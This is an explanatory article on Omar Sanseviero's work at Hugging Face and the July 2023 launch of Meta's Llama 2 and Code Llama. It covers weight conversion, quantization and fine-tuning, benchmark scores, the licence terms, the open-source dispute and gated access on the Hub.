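# Omar Sanseviero, Hugging Face and the Launch of Llama 2

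## Who is Omar Sanseviero, and what did a "Chief Llama Officer" do?

Omar Sanseviero is a machine-learning engineer who worked from 2021 to 2024 at Hugging Face, a company whose website is the main public repository of AI models. By the end he was its head of platform and community, with the joke title "Chief Llama Officer". The title refers to Llama, a family of language models from Meta, the company that owns Facebook. Hugging Face helps Meta distribute those models, and Sanseviero helped prepare the second generation, Llama 2, for its release in July 2023.

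### Hugging Face and the Hub

Hugging Face started with a talking emoji companion, according to *Why the Future of Machine Learning is Open Source with Huggingface's Clem*, Conviction's notes to a podcast with Hugging Face co-founder and chief executive Clem Delangue. The company moved away from that product and built the Hub, a website where anyone can upload a model, a dataset or a small working demo, which it calls a Space. Each upload has its own repository, a folder that holds the files, their history and a page of documentation. The arrangement is similar to GitHub's, and the podcast notes describe the company as trying to become the GitHub of machine learning.

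The company also maintains free software libraries. The best known, Transformers, lets a programmer load and run a model in a few lines of code, whichever laboratory trained it. A model with a new design does not run in Transformers until somebody writes the code for it, so a laboratory that wants people to use its model as soon as it is released has a reason to contact Hugging Face beforehand. The company earns its money from paid computing and from services to businesses.

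At the end of June 2023, three weeks before Llama 2 came out, Sanseviero (2023) said in his talk *Open Source ML* that the Hub had over 200,000 models, 45,000 datasets and 60,000 Spaces. Two years later, the RAISE Summit conference's *Clément Delangue* put the total at more than 3 million, with over five million users.

### Weights, and who may have them

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. The smaller of the two Llama 3 models released in 2024 has 8 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 16 gigabytes, the amount of memory Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists for running the model. Storing the weights at 4 bits each, a form of quantization, reduces this to about 7 gigabytes, which many consumer graphics cards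 can hold. Some models perform poorly after quantization, and finding out why was everyday work for Sanseviero's teams.

The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private. Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a repost of a Vice report, noted in early 2023 that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offered their newest models only through consumer products or an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model. This allows the company to watch for misuse and cut users off. With an open-weight model, people can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data to change what it does. The maker has no practical way to take the model back.

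"Open source" is a narrower term that covers releases under a licence meeting the Open Source Definition, which bars discrimination against persons, groups or fields of use. In his June 2023 slides, Sanseviero compared three popular models: Falcon, under the standard open-source licence Apache 2.0; StarCoder, a model for writing code, under OpenRAIL, a type of licence that forbids a list of harmful uses; and the first LLaMA, marked "Non-commercial". People could download the weights of all three, but only Falcon's licence meets the definition. The split between open-weight and closed models has lasted. In December 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka listed in *Blog and Notes* a comparison of how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

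### The first Llama and its leak

Meta released the first model, then spelled LLaMA, in February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. It let approved researchers download the weights, which was more than its competitors did, but ruled out commercial use. Within weeks, someone on the message board 4chan posted a torrent, a link for copying the files from other users' computers, which made the weights available to anyone. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023), published on 8 March, describes how the leak restarted an argument over whether companies should publish such models at all. In June, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) asked Meta in a letter how it had assessed the risk, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies given the model's "unrestrained availability".

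Developers were more favorable. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepted that spam, scams and propaganda were real risks, but argued that earlier open models such as BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B had so far done much more good than harm. It also noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked files regardless, while conscientious researchers would keep to Meta's terms. Stanford researchers had already fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca, a version that follows instructions.

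By the spring of 2023 anybody could get hold of the first Llama, a strong language model, but companies could not legally build products on it. Llama 2 was news well beyond the research world because a commercial licence would remove that obstacle. The Decoder reported before the launch that Meta meant Llama 2 to be more than a research project.

### From Google to Hugging Face

Sanseviero came to this from Google, where he joined the Google Assistant team in Zurich after two internships at the company. AbeBooks' author biography, *Omar Sanseviero*, lists on-device language models among his work there, along with training models and building the systems that serve them to users. He was also briefly a product manager on TensorFlow Graphics, a computer graphics library, as a part-time side project (a "20%" project, in Google's terms). Outside work he co-founded AI Learners, a Spanish-speaking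 community for people studying AI.

Stackforce's *Omar Sanseviero*, a recruiting-site profile, dates his full-time work at Google from June 2019 to April 2021 and his time at Hugging Face from May 2021 to October 2024. Scraped profiles are not the best evidence for exact months, but nothing else contradicts these. He began as an engineer, and EuroPython's *Omar Sanseviero*, a speaker page for the 2022 conference, lists him as a machine-learning engineer in the open-source team. He then helped launch Spaces and build up the company's developer-advocacy group, according to the career summary published by the conference organiser AI Engineer. By mid-2023 he was leading engineers.

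### The title

Sanseviero gives his fullest account of the job in an interview with DX.Tips, *Decentralizing DevRel*. The interview is undated, but the projects he mentions as recent place it in mid-2024. "DevRel" is short for developer relations, the work of helping outside programmers use a company's tools and relaying their complaints to the company. Asked what a Chief Llama Officer does, Sanseviero answered "Memes!", then said more seriously that another company might call him "Head of Platform and Community".

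He described the job as half leadership and half hands-on technical work. He directed several teams: developer advocacy, machine learning on phones and other small devices, a "Moonshot Factory" for experimental work, and Argilla, a dataset-building start-up that Hugging Face had just bought. He also looked across the company for projects that might matter and connected people who were working on related things without knowing it. A significant part of his technical work was collaborating with outside partners to release new models, such as the latest Llama models and Gemma, Google's open-weight family. He called each release "unique, intense, and fun".

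None of this is specific to Llama, and the title did not put him in charge of Meta's Llama models. His colleague Leandro von Werra also had a joke title. AI Data Analytics Network's *Leandro von Werra* lists him as "Chief Loss Officer", a pun on the "loss", the error score that training is meant to reduce. A Hugging Face job advertisement on the recruiting site Built In, for a post called "Wild Card", lists a viral meme with source code among the achievements that might qualify an applicant. Google Cloud's *Omar Sanseviero*, a later biography written for Google's own events, omits the llama title and says that he had led Platform and Community.

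It is harder to say when he took the title, and whether he had it when Llama 2 came out. The programme for his talk of 28–29 June 2023 lists him as "Machine Engineering Lead". A word is presumably missing, since the same organiser's speaker page, apidays' *Omar Sanseviero*, has "Machine Learning Engineer Lead". Chatbot Summit's *Omar Sanseviero*, a page for a London conference on 11–12 October 2023, describes him similarly. The organisers were probably using a text from before Llama 2, since the page credits the Hub with only 35,000 datasets, fewer than the 45,000 on his own slides in June. The page is therefore weak evidence that he still lacked the title nearly three months after the launch.

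Sanseviero introduces himself as Chief Llama Officer on his personal website. The page mentions the rush to get Llama 2 ready, so he wrote or revised it after the launch. It also gives the number of Spaces as over 400,000. According to figures in his interview, there were 187,000 Spaces in June 2023 and 650,000 a year later, which would date the page to around the turn of 2024. The first dated post on his blog, "hackerllama", is from 15 December 2023. The Stackforce profile lists the title for his whole time at the company, from May 2021, but that is almost certainly his last title applied backwards, since the first Llama was then nearly two years away.

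No source establishes when Sanseviero became Chief Llama Officer. He probably took the title after the Llama 2 launch and had it by early 2024, though colleagues may have used it as a nickname long before it appeared in a conference programme. Accounts that say Hugging Face's Chief Llama Officer launched Llama 2 are therefore probably using the title too early.

### Releasing models without quarterly targets

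Many technology companies use OKRs ("objectives and key results"), goals that each team sets for the quarter and then measures itself against. Hugging Face, which had about 215 employees at the time of the interview, did not use them. Sanseviero explained that his team had to move quickly, because a lab might announce that a huge model was coming next month and they would need to drop what they were doing to make it usable.

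Instead of plans, the company relied on written communication, mostly over Slack and GitHub, where staff could see what other teams were working on and join in. Sanseviero gave the example of Llama 2, which people from all kinds of teams helped get into good shape without a formal process to assign them. Employees also promoted their own work. Whoever built a tool wrote the blog post about it and was responsible for whether anyone used it. Delangue likewise said on the podcast that every employee was responsible for building the community.

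Sanseviero chose between projects using an idea from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, dividing its time between exploring untried actions and exploiting those that have worked before. His teams would try something small, put more staff on it if people took it up, and stop if they didn't. He admitted that, as a result, priorities kept changing and new employees could struggle to work out what the company expected of them.

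Two of the team's main metrics were the number of repositories on the Hub and usage by logged-in users. Repositories had grown from 780,000 to 2.3 million in a year. These totals are well above the counts on Sanseviero's June 2023 slides, which add up to about 305,000, most likely because the larger figures include private repositories. He ranked downloads and installations above likes and GitHub stars, and revenue was not the team's primary goal. He was also wary of measurement in general. He said he had seen at Google that measuring too much too early does harm, because staff can game a number or chase it for a performance review.

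These two measures help explain why Llama deserved so much of the company's effort, although Sanseviero did not draw the connection himself. Every uploaded fine-tuned or quantized version of a popular model adds another repository. Under Meta's terms, users also had to fill in an access form to get Llama 2 on the Hub, which required an account. A widely used open-weight model therefore raised both figures, even though Hugging Face had not trained it and did not own it.

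### Llama after Llama 2

On 18 April 2024, Meta released Llama 3, the latest in a series that Goldman (2024), in *As Meta debuts its Llama 3 model, today's generative AI landscape is*, counted among the most popular open models. Hugging Face's launch post shows what supporting a release involved by then. The company had five models on the Hub, support in a new version of Transformers, a public chat page for the largest model, ways to deploy the models on Google's and Amazon's clouds, and a recipe for fine-tuning the smaller one on a single graphics processor in about four hours. Much of the work was fiddly. The chat versions of Llama 3 require conversations in one exact format, and they can end a reply with a special marker that a program must recognise as a signal to stop. Hugging Face had to find and document such details before users ran into them.

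It is hard to isolate Sanseviero's share in this. The post's acknowledgments list sixteen contributors at Hugging Face and thirteen people at Meta, but not him. That proves little, since people who write such posts do not usually thank themselves. The list includes Vaibhav Srivastav, for debugging and experiments with quantization. Hugging Face had hired him as a developer advocate for audio, and his work had since spread to language models. The interview is better evidence of Sanseviero's role, because he gave the latest Llama models, which in mid-2024 were the Llama 3 generation, as an example of the releases he worked on with partners.

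His Llama work continued with Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, which included versions small enough to run on a phone. His Hugging Face profile, *Omar Sanseviero*, lists the welcome post for that release among his articles. If the Stackforce dates are right, he left Hugging Face the following month, and by the end of the year he was at Google DeepMind.

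## What did Hugging Face release with Llama 2 and Code Llama?

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and Hugging Face had the models on the Hub and working in Transformers the same day. Philipp Schmid, Omar Sanseviero, Pedro Cuenca and Lewis Tunstall wrote the company's announcement, a blog post titled "Llama 2 is here - get it on Hugging Face". Hugging Face also published a Chinese translation, *Llama 2 来袭*, by Matrix Yao, an engineer at Intel.

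Hugging Face was one of several places to get Llama 2. Meta called Microsoft its preferred partner for the launch and also offered the models through Amazon's cloud. Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week. Hugging Face's particular contribution was the software that let people use the model files after downloading them.

### Twelve repositories

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Meta released each size as a base model, which continues the text it receives, and as a chat model, which Meta had trained further to answer users. Hugging Face hosted each model twice, once in Meta's file format and once in the format that Transformers reads, for a total of twelve repositories.

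The four authors listed what had changed since the first Llama. Meta had trained the new models on 40% more tokens (words or pieces of words) and doubled the amount of text they could handle at once, to about 4,000 tokens. Grouped-query attention also made the 70B model faster. As a language model writes, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token and uses them to work out the next one. Many "attention heads" do this in parallel. In the first Llama each head had its own keys and values, but in the 70B model groups of heads share them, so there is less to store and move. The authors were most excited about the chat models, which Meta had adjusted using people's judgments of which answers were better.

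### Converting the weights

Meta had split its larger models into pieces so that several graphics processors could each hold one. The conversion script in Hugging Face's *Add support for Llama 2* (2023), the code change that brought the models into Transformers, takes one file for the 7B model, two for the 13B and eight for the 70B. Each piece holds a slice of every weight matrix, so the script loads all the pieces and joins the slices. It then reorders some of the numbers to match how Transformers handles word positions, and saves the result with a short file describing the model's dimensions.

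Everything has to be in memory at once. According to Hugging Face's *Llama2*, the library's documentation page, converting the largest model at 16 bits takes about 145 gigabytes of RAM, roughly nine times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Hugging Face did the conversion once and uploaded the results. After that, anyone with access could load a model by giving its name. The launch post has an example of about 20 lines of Python, which loads the 7B chat model and asks for shows similar to *Breaking Bad* and *Band of Brothers*. (The model recommended *The Sopranos*, *The Wire* and *Mad Men*.)

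The code change was fairly small because Transformers could already run the first Llama. Arthur Zucker's change added 538 lines across 20 files and went into the library at 21:18 Paris time on launch day. Llama 2's entry in the library's model list linked to Meta's paper at an address ending in "XXX", presumably a placeholder from before Meta had published the real address.

### Running, serving and fine-tuning

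Users first needed version 4.31 of Transformers, which provided scripts for running and training Llama 2, 4-bit loading, and ways to export the model to other software. It also used safetensors, a safer file format that cannot hide a program that runs when someone opens the file.

*pypi transformers 4.31.0*, a copy of the release notes, describes another feature of that version, a way to give Llama models longer texts than they had seen in training. Llama keeps track of word order by rotating the numbers that represent each token by an angle that depends on the token's position. A model trained on 4,000 positions does badly at position 8,000 because the angles there are outside the range it was trained on. "Linear scaling" divides every position number by a constant, in this case two, so that 8,000 positions fit within that range. Hugging Face called the feature experimental and linked in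 its documentation to a thread on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA about how the scaling methods behaved.

Hugging Face offered Text Generation Inference, its serving software, to people who wanted to run Llama 2 for many users at once. The software adds new requests to the batch a processor is already working on, sends out words as the model produces them, and can split one model across several processors. Hugging Face used it to run a public demo of the 70B chat model and its chat site, HuggingChat.

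Customers who did not want to manage machines could pay for Inference Endpoints. They clicked "Deploy" on the model's page and chose hardware, and Hugging Face ran the model. Hugging Face recommended one Nvidia A10G for the 7B model, one larger A100 for the 13B, and eight A100s for the 70B. Customers whose account limits did not allow an A100 had to email the company to request access.

The post also came with a fine-tuning script, available on Leandro von Werra's GitHub account. Its example trained the 7B base model to follow instructions, using a public dataset of conversations. After training, the script could merge what the model had learned into its weights and save them in a form ready for serving. According to the post, this would work on a single Nvidia T4, a 16 GB card available through Google Colab.

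### How a 7B model fits on a 16 GB card

The 7 billion weights of the smallest Llama 2 model take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantized files are a little bigger than this calculation gives, because quantization adds scaling factors and usually leaves parts of the model at higher precision. For example, a 4-bit version of the 7B chat model that the user TheBloke uploaded to Hugging Face is 3.90 gigabytes.

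The 16-bit weights would just fit on a T4, leaving 2 gigabytes for running the model, but ordinary fine-tuning would not fit. It needs a gradient for every weight, which is a number showing which way to change that weight. The gradients alone would take another 14 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the usual training algorithms also keep two running averages per weight.

The script got around this with QLoRA, a method from the University of Washington. QLoRA loads the model at 4 bits and freezes it. It then adds pairs of much smaller matrices alongside the big ones, and training changes only the small ones. Many matrices in the 7B model measure 4,096 by 4,096 and hold about 16.8 million numbers. A pair measuring 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096 holds about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The 16 is adjustable, and a larger number allows bigger changes but uses more memory. Multiplying the pair together gives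 a matrix of the original size, which the program adds to the frozen one. The frozen weights take up 3.5 gigabytes, which leaves about 12 for the small matrices, their gradients and the intermediate results.

The same arithmetic explains the hosting advice. The 13B model needs 26 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, slightly more than the 24 on an A10G, and the 70B needs 140, too much for any one A100. Transformers loaded weights at 32 bits by default, whatever the precision of the file, so a user who forgot to change that setting doubled the 7B model's requirement to 28 gigabytes.

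### How good was Llama 2 in 2023?

The launch post compared Llama 2 with other open-weight models using scores from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages the results of several automated tests. These are the July 2023 figures, from lowest to highest:

| Model | Training tokens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 47.01 |
| MPT-7B | 1 trillion | 48.7 |
| Llama-7B | 1 trillion | 49.71 |
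| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 54.32 |
| MPT-30B | 1 trillion | 55.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 trillion | 58.67 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 61.5 |
| Llama-65B | 1.5 trillion | 62.1 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 2 trillion | 66.8 |

The gains are clearest for the smaller models. Llama-2-7B scored 4.6 points higher than the first Llama of the same size, after training on twice as much text, and Llama-2-13B beat MPT-30B, which has more than twice as many weights. The largest models are harder to compare. Hugging Face had not finished testing the 70B base model on launch day, so the table compares a Llama 2 chat model with Llama-65B, a base model. Some of the 4.7-point difference may come from the chat training.

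The table included no closed models. The authors wrote that Llama 2's chat models performed about as well as ChatGPT, but they based this on Meta's own tests with human judges.

### Code Llama

Five weeks later, on 24 August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programmers, under the same licence. Hugging Face again had working software ready, along with a post, *Code Llama*, which describes models with 7, 13 and 34 billion weights. Meta made them by training Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens, mostly publicly available code. It then made two more versions of each size. One had a further 100 billion tokens of training for the programming language Python, and the other, called Instruct, follows requests in plain English.

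Llama 2 and Code Llama generated part of the Instruct training data. Llama 2 generated programming questions like those in job interviews, and Code Llama generated solutions and tests for them. Meta then ran the solutions against the tests.

The most useful new ability for a code editor was infilling. An ordinary language model only continues from the end of a text, but a programmer's cursor is usually somewhere in the middle. Meta trained some of the models to fill a gap using the code before and after it. In Hugging Face's example, the model is given the first line of a function for removing unusual characters from text, and its last line, "return result". The model fills in a description of the function and the loop that removes the characters. Only the base and Instruct versions of the 7B and 13B models could do this.

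Infilling requires special separators in the right places, and mistakes with them are hard to find. Hugging Face's software therefore let users mark the gap with a single placeholder, and the library constructed the rest of the prompt. The company also updated its VS Code editor extension, originally part of the StarCoder project, to work with the 13B base model.

Code Llama could also read much longer texts than Llama 2. Meta trained it on sequences of 16,000 tokens, four times Llama 2's limit, and it could handle up to 100,000. Hugging Face credited recent work on position scaling for this, including discoveries by "the community". Meta used a variant that changes how fast the angles encoding each token's position rotate, instead of compressing the position numbers. It set the rotation for texts longer than those in the training data, so the model could go beyond 16,000 tokens.

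The Code Llama release was otherwise much like the one for Llama 2, with support in the serving software, paid hosting, a demo of the 13B model, and the 34B Instruct model on HuggingChat. Loading the 34B model in 4-bit precision reduced its weights from 68 gigabytes to 17, small enough for a high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's 3090.

Hugging Face's post gives Transformers 4.33 as the first version with Code Llama, but overctrl's *release notes* (2023), a copy of the notes for a Transformers release that added the model, is dated 6 September, after the model's launch. Presumably, anyone using Code Llama on launch day had to install an unfinished version of the library, and the company updated the post later.

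### The code scores

Hugging Face compared the models on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The model sees the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and writes the rest. A program then runs the result against a set of tests. The score is the percentage of exercises the model gets right with one attempt. A project called MultiPL-E had translated the exercises into more than a dozen other programming languages, which gave a JavaScript score and an average across languages. These are some of the results from the post:

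| Model | Python | JavaScript | Average | Training data known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama-34B | 45.11 | 41.66 | 33.89 | No |
| CodeLlama-34B-Python | 53.29 | 44.72 | 33.87 | No |
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 50.79 | 45.85 | 35.09 | No |
| CodeLlama-13B | 35.07 | 38.26 | 28.35 | No |
| StarCoder-15B | 33.57 | 30.79 | 22.74 | Yes |
| OctoCoder-15B | 45.3 | 32.8 | 24.01 | Yes |
| WizardCoder-15B | 58.12 | 41.91 | 32.07 | No |

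Code Llama's 34B base model scored 45.11 on Python, against 33.57 for StarCoder, but it was more than twice the size. CodeLlama-13B, which was similar in size to StarCoder-15B, scored 35.07, only 1.5 points more, after more than twice as much training. Its lead in JavaScript was larger. The best Python score in the table came from WizardCoder, a third party's fine-tuned version of StarCoder, which beat even the Code Llama model that Meta had specialised in Python. Code Llama's 34B Instruct model had the highest average score across languages.

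Meta soon improved on these results. It added a 70B version of Code Llama on 29 January 2024, according to an update to its *Introducing Code Llama, a state-of-the-art large language model for coding* (2023). The revised *Code Llama* paper (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports a top HumanEval score of 67%.

Hugging Face marked the training data of every Code Llama model as unknown and wrote, "Unfortunately, there is not more information about the dataset." This affects the models' scores as well as their openness, because HumanEval's exercises are public and outsiders could not check without the dataset whether Meta had accidentally trained on copies of them.

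### Who did the work?

Sanseviero clearly worked on both launches, but so did many of his colleagues, and his later title doesn't show that he ran them.

Sanseviero is the second of four authors on the Llama 2 post. The people who wrote the code for Transformers are not on the byline. The documentation credits Zucker, with contributions from Lysandre Debut, and the code change lists Sylvain Gugger as a co-author. Schmid also published his own guide, *LLaMA 2*, which collected resources on prompting, training and deploying the models.

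A mirrored copy of the Code Llama post has no byline, but one of the model repositories on Hugging Face has a public change history with 14 entries from six people. Schmid created the repository, Loubna Ben Allal uploaded the weights, and von Werra added a copy in the safetensors format. Cuenca corrected links and filled in the section on what the model could do, and Tunstall added the conversation template. Sanseviero made four of the changes, all to the README file, which holds the model card, the documentation page that visitors see first.

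This doesn't show that he only edited documentation, because launches are coordinated in calls and chat messages, which leave no trace in a repository. The coordinator may well also be the person who tidies up the public page at the end, and that role would fit his own description of the job. But he said in the DX.Tips interview that all kinds of teams helped with Llama 2, which sounds more like a shared effort than a project with one person in charge, although he may have been modest.

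Sanseviero may have coordinated some or all of the work, but there is no direct evidence that he did. He co-authored the Llama 2 announcement and was one of at least nine Hugging Face employees named on the posts, code and repositories for the two launches.

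## What did the licence allow, and how did gated access work?

Sanseviero and his colleagues had made Llama 2 easy to run, but users still needed the weights, and Meta set the terms for those. Users had to accept Meta's licence, which allowed much more than the first Llama's terms had. To download the weights from Meta's pages on the Hub, they also had to request access and wait for approval.

### The licence

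Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* gives users a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. Users own their modifications. A company could therefore fine-tune Llama 2 on its own documents and sell a product built on the result without paying Meta.

Users may also pass the model on without asking Meta, but they must supply a copy of the agreement with Llama 2 or any model derived from it. Copies of Meta's own files also need a text file with a copyright notice. The terms cover recipients too, because using or distributing any part of Llama 2 counts as accepting the agreement, even without clicking "I Accept".

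Several terms protect Meta. Users get no warranty and must indemnify Meta against third-party claims over their use of the model. If they sue Meta claiming that Llama 2 infringes their intellectual property, they lose the licence on the day they file. Meta can also terminate the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete the model.

The licence incorporates an acceptable use policy, a long list of prohibited uses of Llama 2. Many are already illegal, such as fraud, human trafficking and writing malware. But the policy also rules out work that is often legal, including military uses and operating critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a later page for developers, gives the example of a company that runs the city of Burlington's electricity grid. It may not use Llama to manage the grid, though companies of this kind may use it for unrelated work.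 Users also may not present the model's output as human-written.

Another clause bars people from using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. Developers had been training small models on ChatGPT's answers, despite OpenAI's terms, and Meta apparently wanted to prevent the same with Llama 2. The programmer and writer Simon Willison gave this explanation on a launch-week podcast, Latent Space's *Llama 2: The New Open LLM SOTA* (2023). He found the wording frustratingly vague, since nobody had settled whether a model with a new design would count as a "large language model". Nathan Lambert, another guest, called such clauses "kind of bogus". He pointed out that people use language models to grade other models' answers, or to generate prompts that they then rewrite, and it isn't clear which of these would break the rule. Meta's developer FAQ describes the restriction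 more broadly than the licence does, as covering any other AI model, "LLM or otherwise".

The best-known condition required a company to get a separate licence, which Meta could refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2023, the calendar month before Llama 2's release. The podcast's hosts mentioned Snapchat and YouTube as services over the limit, and one of them joked that Meta should name the companies it had in mind. As Willison noted, the test applies only to that month. A start-up that reached 700 million users in 2025 could continue using Llama 2 under the ordinary terms.

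### Was Llama 2 open source?

Ten days after the launch, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, wrote in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) that Meta believed in "open sourcing technology" and had applied this philosophy to Llama 2. He cited the company's experience with its machine-learning library PyTorch and with OCP, a project for sharing data-centre hardware designs.

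The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition, asked Meta to correct its description of Llama 2 as open source. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it argued that the licence breaks both of the definition's bans on discrimination. The 700-million-user condition treats some companies differently from everyone else (point 5, on persons or groups), and the acceptable use policy excludes whole areas of work (point 6, on fields of endeavour).

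The Open Source Initiative welcomed the wider access and didn't dispute that Meta might want to limit use by competitors. But it argued that nobody can predict which uses of a technology will be valuable. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets. Meta's policy excludes work on controlled substances and critical infrastructure, some of which could be very beneficial. The organisation objected even to the requirement to obey the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

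Meta justified releasing the weights mainly by citing the benefits. In *Introducing Code Llama, an AI Tool for Coding* (2023), it wrote that a public release lets the whole community evaluate the models, find problems and fix vulnerabilities, and helps people build new products. On the Llama 2 model card, it also argued that the release would spare others the emissions of repeating the training. Meta estimated that the training had emitted 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and said it had offset the full amount.

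These are reasons for releasing the weights, but they don't answer the objection to calling Llama 2 open source. Outsiders can test a model for flaws even if its licence forbids using it to run a power grid. The comparison with PyTorch doesn't help Meta either, because PyTorch has an ordinary open-source licence. The Open Source Initiative was right under the definition as written. Meta later became more careful, at least in its developer FAQ. Meta answers the question there of whether Llama models are open source by saying they have "a bespoke commercial license", without a yes or no.

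Some people close to the launch also avoided the term "open source". Willison preferred "openly licensed". Lambert wrote in his newsletter post *Llama 2: an incredible open LLM* (2023) that "Technically, the model is not open-source", and suggested "open release" instead. He added this on 19 July, the day after the launch, when he also corrected the post's title. He objected that neither the use nor the development of the model was fully open to the public, whereas the Open Source Initiative based its case on the licence alone.

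Lambert was a researcher at Hugging Face at the time. He said on the *Latent Space* podcast that he was helping lead its work on training models from human feedback, and that he had seen details of Llama 2 early because the company was collaborating on the release. So at least one employee of Meta's distribution partner publicly rejected the "open source" label almost immediately. He was writing in his own newsletter, though, so the post is not evidence of the company's position. In the same post, he also called the model a huge leap forward for open source.

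### The later Llama licences

Meta has since loosened one of the conditions and added others. The first Llama 3 licence still banned using Llama's output to train other models, but from Llama 3.1 onward Meta allows this if the developer gives credit. A developer who distributes a model trained on data generated by Llama 3.1 must start the model's name with "Llama". Products built on Llama 4 must prominently display "Built with Llama", and Meta explains that a mention on the last page of a four-page article would not be enough.

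The Open Source Initiative's follow-up on the Llama 3 series, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, repeats the objections under points 5 and 6. The organisation had by then published a separate definition of open-source AI, but it argued that Llama's failure was clear without that definition. It also complained that the newer licences excluded people in the European Union without explanation.

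That complaint is broader than the restriction Meta describes, which covers only multimodal models, those that handle images or other media as well as text. A commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum quoted the Llama 4 version, which withholds the licence for these models from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. According to Meta's FAQ, Europeans can still use products that other companies build with the models. An EU resident who works for an American company can use the models at work, but not for a personal project at home. The restriction still clearly discriminates against a group of people. Llama 2's licence had no equivalent, and it names Meta's Irish company as the licensor for users in the European Economic Area.

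The licence's conditions mattered less when Llama had few rivals. In April, Willison (2025) called the "janky license" a growing liability for Meta because developers could now choose Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek or Qwen instead.

### Getting through the gate

Any publisher on the Hub can switch on a gate for its own models. Hugging Face's documentation page *Gated models* describes two kinds. With automatic approval, the default, users agree to share their username and email address and get the files immediately. With manual approval, a request stays pending until the publisher accepts or rejects it. Rejected users cannot ask again, and a publisher can withdraw access from anyone at any time. Approval goes to individuals, so every member of a research group needs their own.

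Users initially had to fill in two forms to get access to Llama 2. The first was on Meta's website, where they accepted the licence and the acceptable use policy. Once Meta had approved them, they logged in to Hugging Face and submitted the second form on the model's page. In the notice on that form, *Access Llama 2 on Hugging Face*, Meta promised an answer in one or two days and warned that the email address on the user's Hugging Face account had to match the one they had given Meta. On the chat model's form, users ticked a box to share their name, email address and username with Meta, and to confirm that Meta had already granted them access.

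The addresses presumably had to match so that Meta could connect a request on the Hub with an approval on its own site. Under "manual" approval, a publisher can accept requests with a script, so a person does not necessarily read each one. The documentation gives Llama 2's initial release as an example of a company handling requests outside the Hub.

Meta, as the publisher, decided whether to grant access. Users sometimes assumed that Hugging Face was turning them down, as in the forum thread *Approved by Llama, denied by HF for Llama2-HF*, where an engineer had received download links from Meta and then a rejection on the Hub. According to the rejection notice, the decision came from "the repo's authors", which for these models meant Meta. In a later thread about Llama 3.3, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, another user explained that Meta's employees decide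 and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene. This fits the documentation, although it is only one user's account.

### How long did people wait?

Al-Dahle reported that Meta received 150,000 requests in the first week, or about 21,000 a day. This was the number of requests, not people or approvals, and he didn't say whether it included the second form on the Hub.

Some users waited far longer than two days. In one thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user who had filled in the forms in the wrong order had been stuck for more than a week. Another had used the right order and was still waiting after ten days, and a third had waited more than a month. Several, including one who had tried three different email addresses, said Meta's website had approved them almost immediately, so the delay was at the second step. People who got access on time had little reason to post, so the thread can't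 show how long a typical user waited.

Meta later simplified the process. In *The Llama Family*, a later version of its organisation page on the Hub, Meta tells users to accept the terms on the Hub itself and states that "Requests are processed hourly." This version lists Llama 3, so it dates from April 2024 or later. In its current instructions, *Hugging Face*, Meta also describes a single form but allows up to a few days for review.

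Sanseviero dealt with some of the complaints about later models. In *Can We Speed Up the Accession Review?*, caiyuhu had received quick approval from Meta's website but had been waiting on the Hub for over three days. Sanseviero linked to another thread, about Llama 3, and closed the discussion. In *Problem to get the access*, he sent Giaka80 to a thread about Llama Guard, a model that checks other models' inputs and answers for unsafe content. Giaka80, who had already waited a week, followed the advice there but replied that the request was still pending. In *Please help*, ghghghfff reported a wait of almost a week, and Sanseviero closed the thread without a visible reply.

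The label "Meta Llama org" appears beside his name in that last thread, which means he belonged to Meta's organisation on the Hub while working for Hugging Face, and so could close discussions on Meta's pages. He may not have been able to approve access requests, since doing so by script requires write access to the repository, which not every member of an organisation has. In these threads he was doing routine support, directing people to existing answers. In *Access request FAQ*, samuelselvan posted such answers for Llama 3 under the same label, telling users that review could take a few days and that the model was unavailable in jurisdictions under comprehensive sanctions.

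### Was Code Llama gated?

Code Llama had the same licence as Llama 2, but Hugging Face's copies were probably open to anyone from the start. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither Meta nor Hugging Face appears to have announced whether access was gated.

Llama 2's repositories belonged to Meta's organisation on the Hub. For Code Llama, Hugging Face employees created a separate organisation called "codellama". The history of Hugging Face's *CodeLlama-7b-hf* (2023) shows them uploading the weights on launch day. The example code in Hugging Face's launch post loads the model without any step for requesting access. In *How To Get Started With Code Llama*, published in the trade publication Maginative, McKay explains that readers must submit a request to download the model from Meta, then offers Hugging Face as an alternative without mentioning a request.

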